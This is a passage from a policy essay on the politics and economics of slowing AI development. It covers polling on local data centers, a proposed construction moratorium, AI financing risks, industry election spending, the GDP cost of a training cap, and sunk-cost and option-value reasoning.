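Some of the variation comes from the questions. Almost nobody gave Gallup a neutral answer, whereas a quarter of Annenberg's respondents neither supported nor opposed a local data center. Strong opposition varied much less, from 44 to 48 percent across the three 2026 surveys. Repeating the same question is a better way to detect a change. Annenberg did so and found that opposition rose from 49 percent in the spring to 61 percent in the summer.

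### Whether jobs or money change minds

In a June 2026 poll by the advocacy group Climate Power (2026), voters named good local jobs as the most convincing reason to support a data center. But many people already expect those jobs. Nearly two-thirds of respondents in the Harvard and MIT survey expected a data center to create long-term jobs, yet opinion on data centers was almost evenly split. In Virginia, 56 percent of voters thought data centers were good for job growth, but far fewer would be comfortable living near a new one.

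The Harvard and MIT researchers tested which beliefs best predicted support. People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than people who expected higher prices. About half of that gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Beliefs about quality of life were the strongest predictor, by a factor of nearly three according to the Salata Institute, or two according to Axios. This comparison is partly circular, because someone who dislikes a project for any reason will probably also expect it to make life worse.

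The University of Virginia researchers asked the 2,642 respondents who did not already support a local data center to imagine a company giving all local residents a one-time tax rebate, and to say how large it would have to be to win their support. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. Richer people asked for more. The researchers calculated that giving the median amount to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million.

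People who name a price in a survey don't have to accept it, so their answers don't show that a payment would change their minds. Loudoun County is a more realistic test. Its data center revenue is about $3,000 per resident a year, which adds up to the survey's median price in less than four years. Residents receive the money as lower tax rates and better-funded services instead of a check, and many don't recognize it as a benefit. In the Washington Post-Schar School poll, 51 percent of Loudoun voters thought data centers were making their tax bills worse, and only 25 percent saw a positive effect on property tax rates, despite the county's cuts. The poll included only 160 people in Loudoun, but those who saw a positive effect would be a minority even with a large sampling error.

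Jobs and money can matter a lot to a town like Jay. Across the country, however, neither has stopped support from falling.

### Why the costs are easier to notice

Homeowners can see the drawbacks of data centers more easily than the tax savings. Their tax bills can rise even when the tax rate falls, if their homes' assessed values rise faster than the rate falls, and the bills don't show what they would have owed without data centers. Amazon has built data centers as close as 50 feet from houses in one Loudoun neighborhood, and neighbors live with the construction before the county collects a full year of revenue from a new data center.

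Electricity costs are another example. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) reports that the independent monitor of the power grid serving Virginia and much of the Mid-Atlantic attributed $9.3 billion of one year's increase in costs to demand from data centers. That is about $140 for each of the region's 67 million people. Some analysts blame much of the increase on the grid operator's faulty forecasts, but households that pay more have little reason to distinguish between the two causes.

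Secrecy adds to the resentment. Companies often require local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. In Hermantown, Minnesota, officials discussed a data center for more than a year before residents found out.

This pattern fits self-undermining feedback. Governments encouraged an industry whose burdens were easier to see than its benefits, and the people who bore those burdens then pressed governments to stop encouraging it. In Virginia, voter support for tax breaks for data centers that create at least 1,000 jobs fell from 61 percent in 2023 to 37 percent in 2026.

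But the tax breaks explain only part of the backlash. Bahar and Wright's figures suggest that most of the largest data centers would have come without the tax breaks, bringing the same noise and demand for power, so a state that had never offered any might have faced much of the same opposition. The policy feedback is clearer for colocation centers, which depend more on incentives.

Distrust of AI may be another cause. Researchers at the University of Virginia ran a randomized experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. They conclude in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) that people weigh the advantages and disadvantages of the other facilities but treat a data center as a chance to judge the AI industry.

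Annenberg's results point the other way. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points, while views of AI's future effect on the country barely changed. Heavy users of AI were much less likely than nonusers to expect it to harm the country (29 percent against 54 percent), but almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60 percent against 64 percent). *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) attributes opposition more to distrust of large companies and government than to feelings about AI, although it relies on an online focus group of 100 swing voters.

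These findings are compatible if distrust of AI makes people receptive to complaints about data centers but didn't cause the recent rise. A steady level of distrust can't by itself explain a sharp change in four months. News of local disputes and higher electricity bills probably explains more of it.

### Whether blocked projects go elsewhere

A town that blocks a data center doesn't slow AI if the developer builds it in the next county. Investors told Axios that many states would still accept new projects and that much of the opposition would fade after the midterm elections (*Data center investors are overlooking the political risks*). In May 2026, while other states were debating bans, Utah officials approved what Clark and colleagues call the largest data center ever.

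Developers can also look abroad. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports an international survey in which people in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Indonesia were among the most supportive of new data centers. Data centers also need reliable electricity and access to chips, so public support alone won't attract the largest sites.

Moving a project to another state takes time, and each additional state that pauses construction leaves fewer alternatives. Texas matters more than a small state with few projects. But local restrictions can only raise the cost of computing and delay its growth. They don't limit what a developer may train on the chips it already has. An audit or a one-year pause may only postpone a building.

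### The moratorium bill as a bridge

In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill that would halt data center construction until certain conditions are met, including the passage of AI safety laws. This would turn opposition to data centers into leverage over AI policy. Residents who want to keep out a data center would have a reason to support AI safety legislation, and people worried about AI would gain allies in rural counties. The bill would also limit exports of computing hardware, making it harder for companies to build abroad instead.

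Such an alliance has some public support. In the Annenberg survey, 61 percent of people opposed local data centers and 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, so at least 29 percent held both views. In Caltech's March survey of 2,187 people, 35 percent supported a national ban on data centers, 20 percent opposed one and 45 percent were unsure.

But opposing a site is different from wanting to limit the industry. Climate Power's respondents opposed data centers in their own communities by 44 to 35 percent but supported building them in the United States by 43 to 34 percent. Congress is even less inclined to impose a moratorium. Data Center Watch found that 16 percent of its newly elected members supported a ban or moratorium at any level of government. The share was 23 percent among Democrats and 3 percent among Republicans.

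The alliance would also be vulnerable to a deal on electricity. Major AI developers have signed a nonbinding agreement with the White House to pay for the new power plants and transmission lines that their data centers need. In a poll by the Rainey Center, an advocacy group, 61 percent of voters wanted Congress to make the agreement binding. Such a law could satisfy people who care mainly about their electricity costs, and they would then have no stake in the bill's AI safety conditions.

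Lower bills probably wouldn't end opposition to individual sites. Among the people who told Gallup they opposed a local AI data center, 50 percent mentioned its effect on local resources, 22 percent quality of life and 20 percent living costs (The Washington Times, 2026). Only 14 percent cited negative views of AI, and they make up about a tenth of all adults. Most people who still objected after bills fell would therefore want protection from noise, water use or pollution, which state and local governments can provide without an AI safety law. The alliance would be more durable if the University of Virginia researchers are right that people oppose data centers as a way of judging the AI industry, because cheaper electricity would do little to change that judgment.

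## Companies, investors and users who would lose from a slowdown

AI policy can determine whether a company that builds data centers or trains models in them makes money, while most people who oppose data centers have many other things to worry about.

### Two kinds of business power

Companies influence governments in two ways. Instrumental power comes from deliberate actions such as lobbying and campaign donations. Structural power comes from governments' dependence on private investment for jobs and growth. A governor who expects a tax to drive away a factory may drop the tax without being lobbied.

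The political scientist Pepper Culpepper found that both kinds of power depend on how closely the public is watching. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan. When few voters cared, managers usually got the rules they wanted because politicians and journalists relied on the managers' expertise. Once an issue became prominent, politicians could win votes by opposing business, and that expertise gave managers less influence.

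Data centers have become a prominent political issue. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania boasted that Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion there was the largest private investment in the state's history. Axios reported that in 2026, while his Republican opponent was campaigning to halt data centers, Shapiro imposed strict new requirements on their developers. Fear of losing investment evidently didn't stop him. But few voters follow how federal tax law treats servers, and few would follow how regulators measure the computation in a training run. If Culpepper is right, the industry has a better chance of weakening a training cap through the cap's technical rules than of defeating a popular cap outright.

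Structural power also depends on whether investors leave. So far they have mostly ignored the new restrictions. "Capital is underwriting decades of demand while politics runs to the next election," a Wall Street executive told Axios. As long as investors think this way, governors lose little by restricting data centers.

### What companies and investors have at stake

Goldman Sachs expected US investment in AI to reach about $600 billion in 2026, or roughly 2 percent of the country's output. A few companies account for most of the increase, and such a small group is easy to organize. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) found that, among publicly traded firms in 2025, all the growth in capital spending and research budgets came from the largest companies that were positive about AI.

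These companies are borrowing more, so their lenders have a stake too. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's chips. The Bank warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others. It also said that AI investment had supported global growth and that the British financial system had remained resilient.

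The Bank of England expected the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this is more than twice the previous year's total and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The industry, including chip makers and data center operators, is borrowing more than the British government. The Bank put the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), that sum includes debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, and measures obligations rather than losses.

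The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, utilities and others involved in financing AI, according to Federal Reserve findings described in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, reported from the same Federal Reserve document that AI-related borrowing grew from under 6 percent of investment-grade bonds issued by nonfinancial companies in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026. The Bank of England's figure of 8 percent is lower, probably because it counts only the hyperscalers and compares them with a wider set of borrowers. In Europe, the ECB judged in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, but that losses could reach them through investment funds and other nonbanks.

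Lenders and shareholders may want different things. A bondholder gets the same interest however good the next model is, and might welcome a training cap that left a profitable company with more cash to repay its debts. A cap is riskier for a lender to an unfinished data center, because repayment may depend on demand that the cap would reduce.

Shareholders depend more directly on growth. Anthropic gained many shareholders on November 19, 2026, when it sold about $81 billion of shares in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. Fortune reported that a company held by the co-founders holds just over half the votes on most matters, so the new shareholders can't force Anthropic to abandon its 14-day wait between models. But they can sell their shares, and a falling price makes it harder for Anthropic to raise money and reward its staff.

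Pension funds that track the stock market own shares in the big technology companies, which gives millions of workers a small stake in AI, but few of them are likely to connect their pension with a rule on training runs. Most of the gains also go to people who are already rich. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) cites Federal Reserve data showing that the highest-income fifth of US households own 72 percent of the country's wealth, while the bottom three-fifths own 15 percent.

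### Election spending in 2026

Much of the AI industry's campaign money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards, but it also has significant backing from an AI company, Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with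 the network, on condition that none of it went to elections.

| Race | Network and position | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic primary, New York's 12th District | Leading the Future, against Alex Bores | Over $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| Democratic primary, New York's 12th District | Public First, for Bores | About $15 million | Bores lost |
| Senate, South Carolina | Two committees linked to Leading the Future, for Darline Graham | $4.8 million | Graham lost |

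Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Estimates of the two networks' spending on the race range from $21.3 million (Sledge) to $27 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*). By Culpepper's reasoning, greater attention to the issue would make it harder for the industry to win later.

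Both networks were more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Among candidates in competitive races, it spent the most supporting Graham, a Republican. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline."

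Graham's defeat doesn't prove that AI money turned voters away. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans either network supported in close races lost. Graham may have lost for the same reasons they did.

Wins can be just as misleading. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry and the model for single-industry committees like these, advertised a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

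A losing campaign can still influence other politicians by making them afraid of becoming the next target. White thinks this fear gave the crypto committees much of their power in Congress, and that their losses have reduced it. Election results can't measure this influence, because it leads legislators to weaken bills or never introduce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but a donor who wanted only to discourage new bills might still consider it effective.

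### People and organizations that use AI

Many more people use AI than invest in it directly. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, report that 55 percent of Americans, and 37 percent of American workers, were using generative AI by August 2025. But bank data cited by Knightley suggest only 2 or 3 percent of households pay for it, typically $20 to $30 a month. The low figure suggests that most users were not yet strongly attached to it, though people can value something they get for free.

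Businesses may be more dependent. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve study (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), reports that a growing share of firms, especially larger ones, use AI, although surveys suggest that most use is shallow. Fitting AI into a company's own systems is often expensive, so a company that has done it would lose more if the model disappeared.

Government agencies also use AI. GAO found that 11 federal agencies reported 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. An agency that depends on AI can argue for it from inside the government, but these counts don't show how many of the uses an agency would struggle to do without.

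Under a training cap, all these users would lose only future improvements, so few would have much reason to fight it. They would fight much harder against a ban that covered today's general-purpose models.

Many workers also expect to lose from AI. In a Pew survey that Axios reported, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Among adults under 30, the figure was 55 percent, mainly because they feared for their jobs. Using AI doesn't reliably lead people to defend the industry either, since heavy users oppose local data centers almost as often as nonusers do.

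By mid-2026, AI had been the most common reason employers gave for job cuts for five months in a row, according to figures Knightley cites from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers attributed 112,713 announced cuts to AI, or 24 percent of the total. Some may blame AI because doing so impresses investors. But research that Soto and colleagues review suggests that AI has affected young workers more through slower hiring, which these announcements would miss, than through layoffs.

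Workers who lose a job to AI could become a constituency for a slowdown, especially if their employer names AI as the cause. People who never get an interview because of AI aren't told why, and unions have a harder time finding them. A training cap would do little for either group if the models already doing the work kept running.

### Is AI too important to the economy to slow down?

Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) warns that a slowdown in data center construction could cause financial difficulties for the whole economy. If so, governments would have a reason to avoid a slowdown even without lobbying from AI companies.

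Estimates of AI's contribution to US growth differ widely. According to Gizmodo, the economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information technology made up 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025, while a Goldman Sachs economist said AI investment contributed "basically zero" over the full year. Much of the difference comes from imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces, so if a company spends $1 million on servers from Taiwan, the investment adds $1 million to GDP and the import subtracts the same amount.

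Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI, net of imports, contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent annual growth rate in the first quarter of 2026, but only 0.14 points in the quarter before (Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026)). Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, attributes about a third of growth in 2026 to AI. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter (BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026)). The economist Menzie Chinn calculated that AI-related investment and imports roughly canceled each other out that quarter (Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026)).

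A third of growth is much less than a third of the economy. If AI investment stayed at $600 billion a year, it would stop adding to growth, but output wouldn't fall. A slowdown would reduce output only if it reduced that investment, and foreign suppliers would bear part of the reduction. In the Federal Reserve economists' figures, net imports of computer equipment offset about 40 percent of AI's contribution in the first quarter of 2026 and about 80 percent in the quarter before. Those figures suggest that the direct loss of output would be roughly 20 to 60 percent of the cut in investment.

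| Share of AI investment that stops | Investment lost, as a share of GDP | Loss of GDP if 80% is imports | Loss of GDP if 40% is imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 40% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The first two rows correspond to a training cap, if frontier R&D's share of AI investment is the same as its share of AI computing. That share of computing was at most a quarter in 2025 and is 40 percent in Epoch AI's illustration of the future. The last row is an extreme case in which all AI investment ends. Even then, the economy would lose only about half a year of growth at the 2.2 percent rate of the second quarter of 2026.

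These figures leave out the drop in spending by people who would lose their jobs, so the full loss could be larger. They also leave out what other industries would gain. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, describes businesses that can't find construction workers because of the boom, and notes that investment in structures other than data centers has fallen since the start of 2025. Home building fell at a 3.3 percent annual rate in the third quarter, which Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes partly to competition from data centers. Some of the workers and money freed by a slowdown would go to these industries, though not immediately.

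A training cap would cost the United States far less than a typical recession, so its direct effects don't support the claim that AI is too important to slow.

### A training cap and a fall in share prices

The more serious economic risk is a fall in share prices. Knightley estimates that US households' financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and that the extra wealth raises consumer spending by about $144 billion a year, or 0.44 percent of GDP. That estimate credits AI with the entire increase in wealth, so it is probably too high. Chinn calculated in *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (Econbrowser, 2026) that GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth did not grow in 2026. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index of large US companies between June and December would have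 been enough to cause this. That reduction in GDP growth is larger than any direct loss from a training cap in the table.

But a training cap wouldn't necessarily cause such a fall. Developers could keep selling the models they have, and they would save some of what they now spend on R&D computing. In 2025, Anthropic spent more on R&D computing than on inference. A cap on every developer would also free each one from having to match its rivals' training runs.

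Share prices depend on the profits that investors expect from better models. A cap would also let smaller developers catch up, which might force the leaders to cut their prices. Investors would probably care much less about a cap they expected to last a year than about a permanent one.

Share prices could also crash without a slowdown policy. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, named delayed profits and weaker public trust as risks to AI investment (EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026)). If prices crashed soon after a government imposed a cap, voters might blame the cap whatever the true cause. Politicians who understand this may hesitate to act while share prices are high.

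### What a crash would do to the industry's power

A crash would slow AI development by itself. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, about half of it financed externally, mostly through debt. If lenders stopped lending, companies would cancel data centers and large training runs. They would also have less to spend on lobbying, and governments would have less growth to lose by restraining them. The 2008 financial crisis similarly ended the influence of the student loan banks.

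A crash could also lead to a government rescue. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might guarantee some of the financing for AI chips, then withdrew the suggestion. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI, but that promise would be harder to keep during a crisis.

A government that guaranteed AI companies' debts, or took shares in them as the US government did in Intel, would lose money if a slowdown reduced the companies' value. Its finance ministry might then oppose a training cap. But a rescue would give the government more control. The US government became General Motors' majority owner when it rescued the company in 2009. In 2011, while the government still held a large stake, General Motors and other car makers accepted much stricter fuel economy standards. Public ownership therefore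 doesn't rule out restraint, although the fuel standards didn't limit how many cars General Motors could sell.

Whether governments would rescue AI companies depends largely on who loses money. When internet shares collapsed in 2000, shareholders bore most of the losses and the government let the companies fail. In 2008 the losses threatened the banks, and governments rescued them. Bank lending and circular financing therefore make an AI rescue more likely than a fall in share prices alone would. But the Bank of England warns that rising public debt is reducing governments' ability to respond to shocks, so some may be unable to afford a rescue as large as the industry would need.

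## Sunk costs, irreversible investment and the value of waiting

The fifth premise of the argument about AI spending is that money already spent makes stopping cost more than it would have at the start. Suppose a government has spent $8 billion on a public computing center, needs another $2 billion to finish it, and is considering whether to stop. Officials might object to stopping for three different reasons.

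One official argues that stopping would waste the $8 billion already spent. This is a mistake, because that money is gone whether or not the government continues. Another points out that spending $2 billion more will produce a computing center worth $5 billion. This is a sound argument for finishing, even though the project was not worth starting at $10 billion. A third official would like to stop but expects builders, suppliers and the host town to punish the politicians responsible. That expected backlash is policy feedback, and it doesn't affect whether the center is worth finishing.

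Better analysis can correct a mistake about sunk costs, but it won't protect a politician from angry builders.

### How much sunk costs influence decisions

In 1981 Congress reviewed the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal that had already cost $1.1 billion. Senator Jeremiah Denton called stopping it an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars." In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) note that senators may have had other motives for supporting the canal but evidently thought this argument would persuade people.

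Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running a company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The company had spent 90 percent of its $10 million research budget when a competitor began selling a better plane. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last $1 million. Other students read that the company had spent nothing on the plane and had $1 million left to invest in it. Only 10 of those 60 students would have invested the money. In a similar test about ski trips, students who had taken economics courses answered no differently from those who hadn't.

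The two psychologists also ran an experiment with real money. They sold theater season tickets at the full price of $15 or at a discount of $2 or $7, chosen at random. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 for people with either discount. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly.

Later researchers found problems with both experiments. In the story about the plane, the company that had spent more was also closer to finishing. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, separately varied how much 582 business students were told a company had spent and how much of the work it had done. On average, students put their chance of approving another $1 million at 60 percent when the project was 10 percent complete and 72 percent when it was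 90 percent complete. The amount already spent had no significant effect, and a second experiment gave the same result. If officials think the same way, a cheap data center that is nearly finished will be harder to stop than an expensive one that builders have barely started.

The theater experiment has a different weakness, because a higher price may have led people to expect better plays. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, avoided this problem by telling 1,806 people in advance that chance would decide what they paid to enter a counting task. People who paid $2.50 kept counting only about a minute longer than people who paid $0.50, in a task that lasted 14 minutes on average. In a second experiment, making people wait longer before they could skip a YouTube advertisement had no overall effect on how long they watched the video. Earlier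 field experiments with water purifiers and mosquito nets hadn't found an effect either.

The sunk cost effect can reverse. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, reproduced the usual bias when people imagined an investment. When people invested real money, those who had invested more at first were less likely to continue.

Company executives may be a better guide to governments than theatergoers, since executives make large decisions with other people's money. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studied takeovers in which the buyer agreed to pay with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rose before the deal closed, the buyer ended up paying more for the same business. Buyers with a cost increase at the 75th percentile were later 8 to 9 percent less likely to sell the business than buyers with one at the 25th. The effect shrank by 30 to 50 percent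 once the chief executive who had made the deal left.

Together, these studies suggest that sunk costs modestly influence real decisions, most strongly when the person deciding is the one who spent the money. A new government should therefore find it easier to abandon its predecessor's AI projects than its own. The Trump administration, for example, had little trouble canceling the Biden administration's chip research awards.

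Sunk costs may still matter as an argument in public debate. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents noticed. The executive expected that once a million tons of steel and concrete were in the ground, "no one in their right mind will stop us."

### When past spending is a useful guide

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that paying attention to past spending is often rational, and they give three kinds of reason.

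Past spending can provide information. If nobody knows how much work a project needs, a long effort may mean that success is near. Reputation can matter too, because a government that abandons projects halfway may have to pay contractors more to take on the next one. A government that has used up its money or time may also be unable to start an alternative, which makes the existing project more attractive.

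*Mnemonomics* (2011) proposes another possible reason, which is that people use sunk costs to make up for what they have forgotten. An official who inherits a project may not know why it began, but can infer from its cost that somebody once thought it promising. This inference is less reliable for public projects, which may have begun because a powerful legislator wanted one for their constituents.

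These arguments are consistent with the rule that sunk costs are irrelevant, because each concerns something about the future, such as the chance of success or the price of the next contract, that past spending helps to predict or has changed. Virginia's governor used the reputation argument when she defended the data center exemption as a commitment the state should keep. That argument is reasonable, but it can justify continuing almost anything unless one estimates how much harm breaking the promise would do.

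### What it is worth to wait

An investment is irreversible if the owner can undo it only at a large loss. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more information is available.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to dam a wild valley. A government that preserves the valley this year can still dam it next year, but the reverse isn't true. If the government expects to learn more about the valley's value as wilderness, it should be less willing to build now, even if it doesn't mind risk. The same year, Claude Henry showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will choose irreversible projects too often, because the average leaves out the chance to respond to news.

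Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can invest now or later holds something like a financial option, and investing uses it up. The expected return should therefore exceed the cost by at least the option's value. They also note that investment in equipment can be irreversible even if there is a market for the equipment. In normal times, a company with too many AI chips can sell them to a competitor, but a cap on training runs would leave many companies wanting to sell at once.

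The half-built computing center shows how the calculation works. Finishing it costs $2 billion. It will be worth $5 billion, unless bad news about AI arrives within a year, in which case it will be worth $0.5 billion. The chance of bad news is 30 percent. In billions of dollars, finishing now is worth

0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 2 = 1.65.

The government could instead wait a year and finish only if the news is good. It would then gain 5 − 2 = 3 with a probability of 70 percent. Because the gain comes later, we multiply it by a discount factor *d*, which is 1 if delay costs nothing and lower if delay is expensive. Waiting is worth

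0.7 × 3 × *d* = 2.1*d*.

If *d* is 0.9, waiting is worth 1.89, which is 0.24 more than finishing now. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.45 from the risk of paying $2 billion for something worth $0.5 billion, but the delay costs 0.21. If *d* is below about 0.79, the delay costs more than waiting saves, so the government should finish now. The $8 billion already spent is not part of the calculation.

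The chance of bad news matters as much as the cost of delay. With *d* at 0.9, waiting is better only if that chance is above one in six. Waiting is pointless if no useful information will arrive, or if the government would finish the center whatever it learned.

Option value can be a reason to continue as well as to wait. Dixit and Pindyck explain that a mine may stay open while it loses money, because reopening it if prices recovered would be expensive. An AI developer that disbanded a research team during a pause might similarly have difficulty rebuilding it.

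### Adding feedback to the calculation

So far the example has ignored politics. Suppose the bad news is that AI has become dangerous enough to need a restriction, and that going without one would do $10 billion of harm. If the center is unfinished, there is an 80 percent chance that the government will impose the restriction. If the center is finished, its users and suppliers resist, and the chance falls to 50 percent. Building now therefore adds an expected loss of

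0.3 × (0.8 − 0.5) × 10 = 0.9.

The first 0.3 is the chance that a restriction will be needed, and the difference in brackets is how much building reduces the chance of getting one. Finishing now is then worth only 0.75, so waiting is better unless a year's delay cuts the project's value by nearly two-thirds.

But a project can also turn people against AI, as many data centers have. If finishing the center raised the chance of a restriction from 80 to 90 percent, feedback would add 0.3 to the value of building.

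| Value in billions of dollars | Finish now | Wait a year (*d* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.65 | 1.89 |
| Building makes a needed restriction less likely | 0.75 | 1.89 |
| Building makes a needed restriction more likely | 1.95 | 1.89 |

These invented numbers show why it matters whether feedback reinforces or undermines a policy. A government that counts only self-reinforcing feedback will wait too often, and one that ignores politics may build when it shouldn't.

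An industry may keep a subsidy because it was strong all along, as with Virginia's exemption. Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, explain how the subsidy itself could help it last. Companies spend money to take advantage of a policy, which makes the policy worth more to them afterward.

A company that earns $10 million a year in its usual business might be able to earn $14 million in a subsidized one, but switching either way costs $3 million. Before switching, it would pay at most $1 million in lobbying to get the subsidy for a year (14 − 3 − 10). After switching, it would pay up to $7 million to keep the subsidy (14 + 3 − 10), because losing it would mean paying $3 million to switch back. The difference is twice the cost of switching. Politicians also need less persuading once the company has switched, because ending the subsidy would waste the money it takes to switch back.

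A policy should therefore last longer if it leads companies to make investments they can't easily put to another use. By this reasoning, owners of existing chips should resist a training cap less than owners of half-finished buildings would resist a construction halt, because the chips could still run inference.

Only the company can lobby in this model, a limitation that Coate and Morris acknowledge. They assume that each citizen loses too little to organize, and if citizens did organize, the subsidy would not survive. This assumption was reasonable for data center tax breaks in 2016, but it is much less reasonable after the votes of November 2026.

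### Irreversible harm and irreversible delay

Capital is only one of the things a government can't get back. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. This can happen when people come to depend on a technology or, in the extreme case, when there is a catastrophe. It can also happen when a technology permanently changes incentives, as nuclear weapons changed relations between great powers.

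Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. If a better model would have led to a new drug a year earlier, no later policy can help the patients it would have saved during that year. Caution therefore does not keep every option open. Whether a government should wait depends on the size and likelihood of the losses from each choice, and on how much it would learn by waiting.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this choice mathematically. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, in which case some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. The more capable the technology is by then, the more damage it does.

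In their main example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, a rate of 5 percent a year, and a sector that has switched has a 50 percent chance of being stuck. At the start, the risk that a disaster arrives and such a sector is stuck is therefore 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent a year. A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain that year exceeds this probability multiplied by its total loss from being stuck.

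In the model, each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should switch to the new technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year.

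If the technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement lengthens the wait because it also makes the technology more damaging if it goes wrong. In the example, society discounts the future at 4 percent a year, so damage that grows by 2.6 percent a year forever is worth about 71 times its first-year amount, and damage that grows by 3.8 percent is worth 500 times that amount. The benefits of success also grow in value, but they last so long that missing the first few years matters little.

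Companies would adopt the technology too early because they ignore the damage to others. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

There are good reasons not to take the 40 or 60 years literally. The surprising result about growth depends on large, permanent damages in sectors stuck with the technology. If damages are smaller than the technology's benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. The model also doesn't work for a technology that improves faster than the discount rate, as some people expect AI to do.

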